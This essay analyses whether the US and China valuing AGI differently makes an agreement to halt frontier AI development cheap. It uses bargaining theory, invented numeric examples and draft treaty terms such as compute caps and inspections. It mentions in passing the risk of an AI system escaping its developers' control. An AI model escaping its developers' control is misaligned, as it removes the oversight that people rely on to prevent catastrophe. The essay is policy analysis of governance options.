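# Do unequal valuations of AGI make it cheap for rival states to limit frontier AI?

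## What would two rivals be trading in a deal to limit frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, and several groups of researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to halt development of more capable models until someone can show how to do it safely. Such a deal would resemble an arms control treaty, in which each side gives up something it might want in return for the other's restraint.

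The two governments may hold very different views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A convinced state expects AGI to be feasible and decisive, whether it wants AGI, fears it or both. A sceptical state gives AGI little weight because it thinks AGI is unlikely, distant or unimportant. Whether this difference helps or hinders a deal depends on what each side would give up and what it would get in return.

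### AGI, superintelligence and frontier restraint

Writers disagree about both what AGI is and when it will arrive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task. In the report's example, an ASI would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

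*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* collects several other definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A government that applies this profit test and one that applies the median-human test could agree on all the facts about the same models and still disagree about how near AGI is.

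It is also unclear when AGI will arrive. Genewein and colleagues think it may come within a decade, but that progress under current methods may also reach its limits by the end of this decade. They accept that AGI may be a "normal technology", whose effects would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. States that are convinced about AGI and states that are sceptical can therefore both find support in informed opinion.

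Frontier restraint means limiting the building of more capable models, for example by capping their size. It does not include limits on using existing models, such as a promise not to attack power grids with AI.

### What one draft agreement contains

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a fifteen-article draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It was written by members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development.

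The MIRI draft centres on a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary steps of arithmetic. Signatories would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that predates the agreement. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers have already exceeded these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training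 it.

A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The draft therefore also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

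To verify compliance, the draft would require states to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The draft authorises sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

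Under such an agreement, signatories would give up future models, but people could keep using the AI they already have. Although the title refers to superintelligence, Scher and colleagues aim to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence. In practice, a state that signs would give up AGI too.

### Prices and surplus

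A dispute between two neighbours illustrates the basic vocabulary of bargaining. Anna's evening drumming is worth €30 a week to her, but it keeps Ben awake, and he values the sleep he loses at €50 a week. If they reach no deal, she keeps drumming, and both judge every offer against this no-agreement outcome. Anna will accept no less than €30 a week to stop, and Ben will pay no more than €50. These figures are their reservation prices, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay.

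Any price between €30 and €50 leaves both better off. At €40, each gains €10, and another price in that range would split the same €20 differently. If drawing up and policing the deal costs each of them €3 a week, €14 remains. This is the surplus, the total gain to both sides compared with no agreement, after the costs of the deal. The deal is a one-sided purchase, in which one party restrains itself and the other compensates it. Ben's money is a side payment, meaning anything of value given for restraint other than restraint of the same kind.

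Now suppose that Ben plays the trumpet, which is worth €20 a week to him and costs Anna €35. They could agree to a mutual limit, in which both put their instruments away and neither pays the other. Anna gains €35 of quiet, loses €30 of drumming and pays her own €3, which leaves her €2 ahead. Ben gains €50, loses €20 and pays his €3, which leaves him €27 ahead. Nearly all of the €29 surplus goes to Ben.

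### Four quantities

People who say that a state "values AGI" are combining four quantities that the neighbours had to estimate separately. This section uses a different letter for each.

The first, b, is what a state expects to gain if its own frontier programme goes ahead, minus the harm it fears from accidents in that programme. Only gains beyond existing AI count, because existing AI survives the deal. The size of b depends on the deal's terms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, even if frontier models stopped improving. If a deal left this trend alone, a state would keep much of the economic benefit of AI, and b would be modest. The MIRI draft would also slow the trend, because it restricts more efficient chips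 and algorithms, so a state would give up more.

The risk of an accident can make b zero or negative. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. As an invented example, suppose a government sees a 90% chance that its programme brings gains worth 100 and a 10% chance that it causes a disaster with losses of 900. The expected gains and losses cancel, so b is zero even though the government cares intensely about AGI.

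The second quantity, e, is the harm a state expects if its rival's programme goes ahead. The harm may be military or economic, or it may come from an accident that crosses borders. Estimates differ even among people who take AGI seriously, including the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one, so even a rival with a huge lead could not safely invade such a power. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. Miles Brundage expects the race itself to bring accidents, misuse or war,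 because competitors cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. In bargaining, e therefore depends on what a government believes, and a government that trusts its nuclear weapons may expect little harm.

The third, q, is the chance that a programme goes ahead without a deal, and each side has its own. It covers only whether the state or its companies continue, because b and e are expectations and already include the odds of reaching AGI. The value of q depends on money, chips, domestic politics and private firms, which may keep building whatever their government thinks. If the rival would have stopped anyway, its promise to stop is worth nothing. Economists call this the problem of additionality, meaning whether a payment changes what the recipient would have done.

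The last, k, is the fixed cost to each side of agreeing: inspection, lost secrecy and political trouble at home. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think this cost is unusually high for AI, because civilian and military systems are so entangled that monitoring would expose a state's military and economic secrets. The MIRI draft, for example, would require each state to list its large chip clusters within 120 days, show inspectors the code and data behind every monitored training run, and admit up to 20 challenge inspections a year, each at 24 hours' notice. This cost does not shrink with the stakes, because inspectors need the same access to a data centre whether or not its government believes in AGI.

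In the neighbours' case, if there is only a one in four chance that Anna will go on drumming, quiet is worth €12.50 to Ben and silence costs Anna €7.50. They would gain €5 between them from a deal, but the paperwork would cost them €6, so the deal is not worth making.

For a mutual limit the four quantities combine as follows:

a state's gain = (rival's q × e) − (its own q × b) − k

The first term is what the state receives, the second is what it gives up, and the surplus is the sum of the two states' gains. For simplicity, the formula assumes that both sides comply and treats b and e as separate sums, although a state may want its own programme largely because its rival has one. It also leaves out third countries, which is a serious omission. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next developer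 caught up, probably within a couple of years.

### What "indifferent to AGI" can mean

A state can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. The table lists four governments that might all seem relaxed about AGI to an observer, or at least unwilling to race for it.

| What the government believes | b | e |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off, impossible or unimportant | near zero | near zero |
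| AGI is coming, but our own programme will not get there | low | high |
| AGI is coming, and anyone's programme could end in disaster | near zero or negative | high |
| AGI will be useful to us, and our nuclear weapons protect us from a rival's | high | low |

Only the first government is fully indifferent. The second and third would readily give up their own programmes and concede a lot to stop the rival's. The fourth wants to keep its programme and has little reason to make concessions in return for restraint from anyone. Public statements seldom make clear which of these positions a government holds. For example, a minister who calls AGI a distraction may mean that it will never work anywhere, or only that it will not work in their own country.

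b and e don't settle whether a state will sign, because k can rule out a deal that the other numbers would justify. A government with a low b and a high e may still refuse inspectors if it has a lot to hide.

Commentators usually describe the United States as convinced about AGI and China as sceptical, but this is contested. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development.

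## Why would unequal valuations make such a deal cheap?

Most trades happen because the two sides value things differently. A baker sells a loaf because she would rather have the money and her customer would rather have the bread. If both put the same value on the loaf, neither would gain from the sale.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. A state sceptical of AGI would think it was losing almost nothing by halting its frontier programme, while a convinced rival that fears the programme would pay a lot to stop it. The rival could offer a payment that it considers trivial but the sceptic considers generous, so the two should find it easy to agree.

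### How differences create gains

Negotiation analysis uses the mathematics of decision-making to advise negotiators. Howard Raiffa set out the approach in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). His colleagues David Lax and James Sebenius developed it in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), which has a chapter on how differences between the parties can benefit both.

In a later article on designing deals, Lax and Sebenius say that most advice tells negotiators to look for common ground, so negotiators often overlook the gains from wanting different things. Sometimes the parties have different priorities. Egypt and Israel could not agree on where to draw a border in the Sinai, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt cared more about sovereignty. They settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag, which gave each country what it wanted most with the other giving up as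 little as possible.

Two sides can also differ in their forecasts. The owner of an electronics company expects it to grow fast, a buyer doubts this, and they cannot agree on a price. Lax and Sebenius suggest that the buyer pay a fixed sum now and more later if the company does well. The later payment is worth more to the owner than it seems to cost the buyer, because she expects to receive it and he doubts that he will owe it.

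People also differ in how much risk they are willing to bear. In Raiffa's example in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, an oil prospector, George, has the right to drill at a site but has little cash. The venture could lose $70,000 or make as much as $200,000. Lloyd, a speculator, can take most of the loss if the well is dry, in return for a larger share of any profit. Under one split, George would swap his share for a sure $5,000 and Lloyd would swap his for a sure $13,000. Raiffa shows that a different split could be worth more to both of them, although the well and its prospects are the same.

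The last difference is in how patient the parties are. If two partners own a building and one needs cash, she can take all the rent for the first two years and he can take it for the next four, so that she gets her money early and he gets more in total.

Raiffa's summary is that "differences beget joint gains". A convinced state and a sceptical one may value the same frontier programme differently because of their priorities, their forecasts or both. Either way, the difference gives them something to trade, although its cause affects what kind of bargain would last.

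### Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) explains how a right can pass to whoever values it more. He imagines a farmer who earns $2 by spending $10 to grow a crop worth $12. A neighbour's cattle will destroy $3 worth of the crop, and the law makes the neighbour pay for the damage. The neighbour would pay anything less than $3 for the farmer to leave the field empty, and the farmer would accept anything more than $2, so they can agree on a price and the farmer stops planting.

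Coase then reverses the law, so that the neighbour owes nothing for the damage and the farmer has to pay if he wants fewer cattle. In Coase's figures, a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops, so the farmer would pay up to $3 for his neighbour not to keep it. Keeping the steer costs the neighbour $3 under either law, because he either pays that sum in damages or turns it down as a payment. He keeps the steer only if it earns him more than that, so the herd is the same size whichever of them the law requires to pay.

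No treaty forbids rival states from building frontier models, so a government that fears its rival's programme must offer the rival something in return for stopping. If Coase's reasoning applies to states, the sceptical state will end up without a frontier programme, because the convinced state values preventing one more than the sceptical state values having one.

Coase's result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which he calls "a very unrealistic assumption". Otherwise the fixed cost k can rule out a deal, as the paperwork did for Anna and Ben.

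### What A would pay and B would accept

In this example, A is the convinced state and B is the sceptical one. The amounts are invented and share one unit, such as billions of dollars. A expects harm of e = 80 if B's programme goes ahead, while B expects to gain only b = 1 from it. Without a deal, the programme goes ahead with probability q = 0.8. The example leaves out the fixed cost of a deal, k, for now.

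Their reservation prices work as Anna's and Ben's did:

B's reservation price = q × b = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

A's reservation price = q × e = 0.8 × 80 = 64

Any price between 0.8 and 64 leaves both better off. At a price of 10, A gains 54 and B gains 9.2. At a price of 50, A gains 14 and B gains 49.2. Their combined gain is 63.2 in both cases.

The table shows the results for other valuations, with q still at 0.8. The last column gives the price at which A and B would gain equally.

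| A's e | B's b | Least B will accept | Most A will pay | Surplus | Price with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 64 | no deal | none |
| 80 | 60 | 48 | 64 | 16 | 56 |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 64 | 48 | 40 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.8 | 64 | 63.2 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 200 | 160 | 400 | 240 | 280 |

In the first four rows, A's fear of B's programme stays the same while B values the programme less and less. At b = 100, B values it more than A fears it, so no price suits both. As b falls, B's minimum price falls and the range of prices that suit both widens.

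A wide range of acceptable prices makes a deal more likely to survive mistakes. If A has misjudged B and the true value of b is 20, a price of 30 still works. The range can also absorb the cost of agreeing. If inspections and lost secrecy cost each state 5, B will want at least 5.8 and A will pay at most 59, which still leaves a surplus of 53.2. These costs matter much more when a state has little to gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. A sceptical state could easily gain too little to meet that condition unless someone paid it.

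### A low price and a large surplus

"Unequal valuations make a deal cheap" can mean that the price is low or that the surplus is large, and neither implies the other.

In the fifth row of the table, A is only mildly worried. A will pay at most 1.6, so the price must be low, but costs of 0.5 on each side would eliminate the small surplus. In the last row, both states care a great deal about B's programme. The surplus is the largest in the table, but A must pay at least 160.

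The surplus also depends more on A's fear than on B's indifference. When b falls from 20 to 1, the surplus grows by only 15.2. Even if B placed no value on its programme, the surplus could not exceed 64, the harm A expects. If A's fear doubled to e = 160 with b still at 1, the surplus would rise from 63.2 to 127.2.

In the original example, B gives up very little and the two states together gain a lot. A's payment depends on how they split the gains. If they split them equally, A pays 32.4, about forty times what B gives up. Raiffa describes a tension in every negotiation between creating a bigger pie and claiming a large share of it. B's indifference makes the pie bigger, but B may still get most of it.

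One of Coase's examples shows how far the price can rise above what the seller loses. A strip of a farmer's land would cost $11 to plant and yield a crop worth $10, so he would normally leave it bare. Suppose, though, that cattle will trample the whole strip and the law makes their owner pay for the crop. If the farmer plants it, he loses $1 and the cattle-raiser loses $10. The farmer can therefore ask the cattle-raiser to pay him to leave it bare. Coase says the price would depend on how shrewdly each of them bargains. Similarly, a state that expects nothing from AGI could still demand a lot from its rival in return for giving it up.

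The cattle-raiser will not pay the farmer more than it would cost to fence off the strip. A convinced state may likewise have another way to protect itself. The United States, for example, already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If A could hold back B's programme just as well with export controls that cost A 15, it would pay at most 15 for B's promise, and the range would shrink to between 0.8 and 15. The figure of 64 applies only if A has no cheaper way to protect itself.

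Governments have no market to show them a fair price for a deal over a rival's AI programme. Raiffa notes that motorists hardly haggle over collision insurance, because a structured market makes the price easy to judge, whereas the owner of an oil tanker heading into troubled waters might have to negotiate. The governments would be more like the tanker owner. B would want to hide how little it cares about AGI, and A would want to hide how much it fears B's programme. A government that has publicly called AGI a distraction will struggle to claim that giving it up is a great sacrifice.

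### Adding issues and payers

A may be unwilling to hand cash to a rival, but the two governments will have other issues to discuss. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined a variety of international cases and found that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or widen a range of possible agreement, but can also shrink or destroy it.

The example of A and B can produce both results. Suppose A offers to drop a tariff, so that A would lose 10 and B would gain 25. B gains 15 more than A loses, so the surplus rises from 63.2 to 78.2. Now suppose B insists that A also give way in a territorial dispute, where A would lose 100, and refuses to compensate A. A would lose more than the 64 it hopes to gain from B's restraint, so there is no deal.

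Sebenius also considers adding parties to a deal. In one example, the owner of a risky business won't sell for less than it is worth to her, and the only buyer, who is more cautious, offers less. If the buyer brings in enough partners to share the risk, the group can offer more than her minimum. Other governments that fear B's programme could join A in a similar way. One halt would protect all of them, so together they could offer up to the sum of their maximum payments, although each would prefer the others to pay.

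### Who makes this argument about AI?

Few writers, if any, seem to have made the whole argument about AGI in print. It is best understood as an inference from several writers' view that China is not racing to build AGI.

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it at all. The government's main aim is to spread AI through the economy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a huge state project to build AGI. They conclude that the United States has an opportunity to cooperate with China on AI risks. They do not say that China would accept limits for a low price, or propose that anyone pay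 it to do so.

A speaker on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* similarly says that American companies are racing to AGI while China runs "multiple races", including one to make models smaller and cheaper and another to spread their use. The speaker adds that Chinese developers also want to keep pace with their American competitors, so b may be well above zero.

A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation comes closer to proposing a bargain. It argues that China's leaders "do not desire superintelligence, they fear they need it to compete" and suggests offering them a deal. However, this argument depends on China's fear of American AI, so China would have a low b and a high e. A government in that position would want American restraint in return and might have little interest in money.

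Other published arguments for a bargain do not require the two states to value AGI differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Two states that valued AGI equally could make that deal, as long as both disliked risk.

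### From scepticism to a low price

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about China, its b may not be close to 1. A government that doubts AGI may still want more capable models for other reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Beijing hopes AI will help the economy move away from low-cost exports, and that Chinese open-source models bring the country soft power. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, writes in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) that Beijing regards technological development as central to the regime's legitimacy. He blames the failure of American export controls partly on demands that China could never accept, and he takes from the political scientist William Norris the idea that economic pressure works only when the target can tolerate the concession. China might be unable to tolerate a halt to frontier AI, whatever its leaders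 think of AGI.

However, a government that mainly wants to spread AI through factories and offices could do much of that with existing models, which keeps b down. How far b falls depends on how much more Beijing expects from the next generation of models than from this one. If b were 60, the surplus in the example would be 16 instead of 63.2.

The value of q also matters, because a state that cares little about a programme may never carry it out. If q were 0.1, A would pay at most 8 and the surplus would be 7.9. DMMF started a forum thread asking whether China would build AGI if Western companies stopped, and one commenter called it "completely costless" for China to profess restraint, since it was nowhere near deploying anything significant. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit Chinese companies with setting the global standard for open-source models, which is a reason to think q is higher. Since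 q covers companies as well as the state, A could reasonably put it at 0.8 while B's government puts b at 1.

### Only B stops

In the worked example, A pays B to halt its programme while A continues its own. If A is the United States and B is China, Chinese companies would stop building more capable models and American companies would continue. MIRI's draft treaty would instead hold both countries to the same cap on training.

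If A pays B to stop, that removes the risk of an accident in B's laboratories but not in A's, which may be the greater risk if A is further ahead. The payment might even help A to race, because A would have one less competitor. A mutual limit would require A to give up a programme that it may value highly, and B's willingness to stop for a small payment doesn't reduce that loss. B could offer A something in return for stopping, but would do so only if it cared enough about what A was building.

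## Why would a state indifferent to AGI want its rival limited?

A state that thinks AGI will never work has little reason to mind if its rival tries to build it, since the rival is wasting money. The sceptical state might accept payment to halt its own programme, but it would not give up much to halt anyone else's. A mutual limit therefore looks like a poor bargain, because the sceptic would have to admit foreign inspectors in return for its rival giving up something the sceptic considers harmless.

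A state that is sceptical of AGI will accept less in return for stopping, but it also places less value on its rival's stopping. This objection and the case for an easy deal can therefore both be right. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists the mix of shared and conflicting preferences as the first condition that affects whether states cooperate with no authority above them. A convinced state and a sceptical one may have little conflict over AGI, but they may also have little shared interest in limiting it.

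### When a mutual limit pays

A state gains from a mutual limit only if the harm it avoids (e) outweighs what it gives up (b) and the cost of agreeing (k), with e and b weighted by the chance that each programme would have gone ahead anyway (q):

(rival's q × own e) − (own q × own b) − k > 0

Suppose A, the convinced state, and B, the sceptical one, agree about what AGI would do, but B thinks AGI is less likely. B's b and e are then A's figures multiplied by a single factor, t, which ranges from 0, if B is sure that AGI will never matter, to 1, if B is as convinced as A. As t falls, B loses less from its own restraint and gains less from A's, at the same rate. Since k stays the same, it will always outweigh everything else if B is sceptical enough.

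A might face less inspection because B is sceptical about AGI. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state can trust others more easily if it can survive their cheating. B believes it could survive A's cheating on an AI deal, so it might not ask to see much of A's data centres. However, A fears B's programme and would insist on inspecting it. Most of the burden of inspection would then fall on B, which gains less from the deal.

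Jervis also notes that a state which loses little when cooperation breaks down leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior". A's threat to restart its own programme would do little to deter B from cheating, because B would hardly care if A restarted.

### Four pairs of states

The table shows four cases, with k set to 5 for each state. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real government.

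| Case | A's b, e and q | B's b, e and q | A's gain | B's gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convinced, B sceptical | 20, 80, 1 | 1, 4, 0.8 | 39 | −1.8 | 37.2 |
| The same, but B would probably stop anyway | 20, 80, 1 | 1, 4, 0.1 | −17 | −1.1 | −18.1 |
| Both convinced, and more fearful than covetous | 20, 80, 1 | 20, 80, 1 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Both convinced, and more covetous than fearful | 90, 80, 1 | 90, 80, 1 | −15 | −15 | −30 |

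When A is convinced and B is sceptical, A's gain is 0.8 × 80 − 1 × 20 − 5 = 39, and B's is 1 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 − 5 = −1.8. B expects a benefit of 4 from A's restraint, but inspection alone would reduce its gain by 5, so it will not sign without compensation. A payment from A of between 1.8 and 39 would make the deal acceptable to both.

If B has only a one in ten chance of carrying out its programme, its promise to stop saves A 8 in expected harm. A would still give up 20 and bear the cost of agreeing. Both states lose, and a payment can't fix this because it only moves money from one to the other. This case may be common among real sceptics. Katzke and Futerman (2025) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state unaware of the military value of superintelligence would have no motive to race for it.

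Two convinced states that mainly fear each other's programmes each gain 55, and neither has to pay the other. If they want AGI more than they fear it, each would rather accept its rival's programme than lose its own. Game theorists call these preferences Deadlock.

The effect of B's scepticism therefore depends on what B would want if it believed in AGI. If B has the covetous valuations in the last row and is fully convinced, a mutual limit leaves it 15 worse off. If it keeps the same priorities but t is 0.05, its b is 4.5 and its e is 4, so the limit leaves it only 5.5 worse off and it would need less compensation to agree. The same doubt would take a fearful B from gaining 55 to wanting compensation.

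B's indifference also weakens A's reason to stop. In the first row, A values its own programme at 20 and B puts the harm from it at only 4. If A kept building and paid B to halt, the two states would share the earlier surplus of 53.2, compared with 37.2 from a mutual limit. On these numbers, a self-interested A would propose a deal that limits only B.

### Doubting the prize but fearing the rival

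The single factor t is a simplification, since a state can see little value in having something and still not want its rival to have it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only it built a line, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built lines, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off".

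The railway was useful to Britain mostly as a response to Russia's. Britain had a low b and a high e, which should have made it keen on a mutual limit. Yet the memo favoured building the railway, and Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building one.

The British planners believed that railways worked, but a state that doubts AGI needs some other reason to fear a rival's programme. It might think that even a small chance of disaster is too high, or fear what a rival that believes in AGI will do to get it. It might be behind and want the leader to stop, or worry about cyber-attacks and accidents that do not require AGI. Some of these reasons support limits on building more capable models, while others support only narrower rules about how states test and use them.

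### A small chance of a very large loss

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Similarly, a government may think AGI unlikely and still want protection against it.

The first row of the table shows how little belief in AGI this might take. B's b is 20t and its e is 80t, so B's gain is 80t − 16t − 5, or 64t − 5. B joins without payment once t exceeds 5/64, or about 0.08, compared with 0.05 in the table. If A puts the chance of AGI at 50%, B would need to put it at only about 4%, and most people would still call that government sceptical. Larger stakes lower the threshold further: if every b and e were ten times as large and k remained at 5, B would need to put the chance at only about 0.4%.

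In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that even someone who thinks warnings of existential danger from AI are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. James Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, and biological warfare has since become a real risk. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

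However, these sums apply only if governments multiply small chances by large losses, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers not to. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still theoretical and nobody has dealt with it. A government that treats a 4% chance as zero has no reason to sign. Rendall and colleagues see similar complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will never fail.

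A small chance of an enormous gain can also tempt a state to build. With the covetous valuations in the last row of the table, b is larger than e, so a mutual limit leaves B worse off at every value of t. The insurance argument holds only if B expects to lose more from A's success than it would gain from its own.

A risk of human extinction would give B a reason to want A limited, because everyone would lose whichever state built the system. But the same risk would make B's own programme less attractive. If b fell below zero, B would want to stop without any deal, and A would not need to offer B anything to stop.

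B's gain also depends on how much risk the deal removes. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will, in the long run, allow people to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a mutual limit only halved the harm that B expects from A's programme, B's gain would be 40t − 16t − 5, which is positive only if t exceeds 0.21. With A's estimate still at 50%, B would have to put the chance of AGI above 10%. A government with that view is much less sceptical than one that puts the chance at 4%.

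Narrower rules would not be enough for a state that reasons this way. A ban on using AI against power grids would not restrain a system that had escaped its developers' control, so the state would want its rival not to build the system at all.

### Fear of what a convinced rival will do

A state that doesn't believe in AGI may still fear a rival that does. A convinced rival might rush AI into its armed forces or try to cripple other countries' programmes. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Weaker states that were falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. Fear of a first strike could also make governments quick to attack, whether or not AI had made such a strike possible.

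Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if other countries believed AI was about to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way across every form of power indefinitely. They think such an advantage may not be possible, partly because the United States would have to be safe from serious retaliation. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first anyway, even at the risk of nuclear war.

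In their model, the rival can fight a preventive war and lose c, or it can wait. If it waits and the leader uses its advantage to end the rival's independence, the rival loses V, which is larger than c. The rival will fight if it is certain of this outcome, but if it is unsure, it will fight only if it thinks the probability is greater than c divided by V.

Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy its adversaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival puts these chances at 20%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of losing its independence is then 4%. If V is 1,000 and c is 200, the rival would fight only if that chance were above 20%, so it waits. But its expected loss is 40, ten times B's e in the first row of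 the table. With e at 40, B would gain 34.2 from a mutual limit and would need no payment.

If B were more sceptical and put the first chance at 2% instead of 20%, its expected loss would be 4 and it would again lose 1.8 from the deal. Fear of a rival's dominance can therefore persuade a government with moderate doubts to accept the deal, but it has little effect on one that thinks AGI is nonsense.

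Even the moderate doubter might accept something other than a limit on building. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a credible commitment by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would let it do so. The United States could make public pledges, require its AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty, and give Congress more say over first strikes. If these steps cut the last of the three chances from 40% to 20%, the rival's expected loss would fall from 40 to 20 without any limit on training new models.

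Such promises are hard to make believable. In one version of the model, the leader keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Spending money in advance does little to show a state's good intentions, because a state that planned to dominate others would be just as willing to spend it. A government's intentions may also change once it has overwhelming power. One of the more speculative remedies is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

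They conclude that such a commitment is hard to make credible when rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, and easier when rivals have realistic doubts. A promise about use is therefore most likely to satisfy a sceptical state. The promise might not be much easier to verify than a cap on training, though. To show that it had no secret systems, the United States might have to let others track large amounts of computing power on its territory, much as it would under a cap.

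Other harms come from a convinced state's fear of its rival's programme and have little to do with its own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Washington increasingly treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and has expanded sanctions and export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a wargame scenario that includes contingency plans for strikes on an adversary's data centres and chip factories. It argues that such plans become thinkable once people regard AGI as decisive.

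A state facing sanctions and threats has a reason to negotiate, whatever it thinks of AGI, but it wants those measures to end. Its rival could stop training new models and still keep every export control in place. The danger of automated war also depends on more than how capable the models are. In November 2024, as China Focus recounts, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human being, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That agreement addressed one of the worst dangers directly without limiting either country's frontier programme.

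### A freeze that suits the state behind

A state that is behind may want its rival to stop, even if it doesn't believe AGI will ever arrive, because each new generation of models puts the rival further ahead in business, intelligence and war. During the Cold War, some Western observers similarly thought the Soviet Union wanted arms control to constrain American technology and make its own military planning easier, according to a paper in the archive of the Nautilus Institute (2012). Others disagreed, and no one in the West knew what the Soviet leaders thought. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might now accept a verifiable mutual pause because it is behind.

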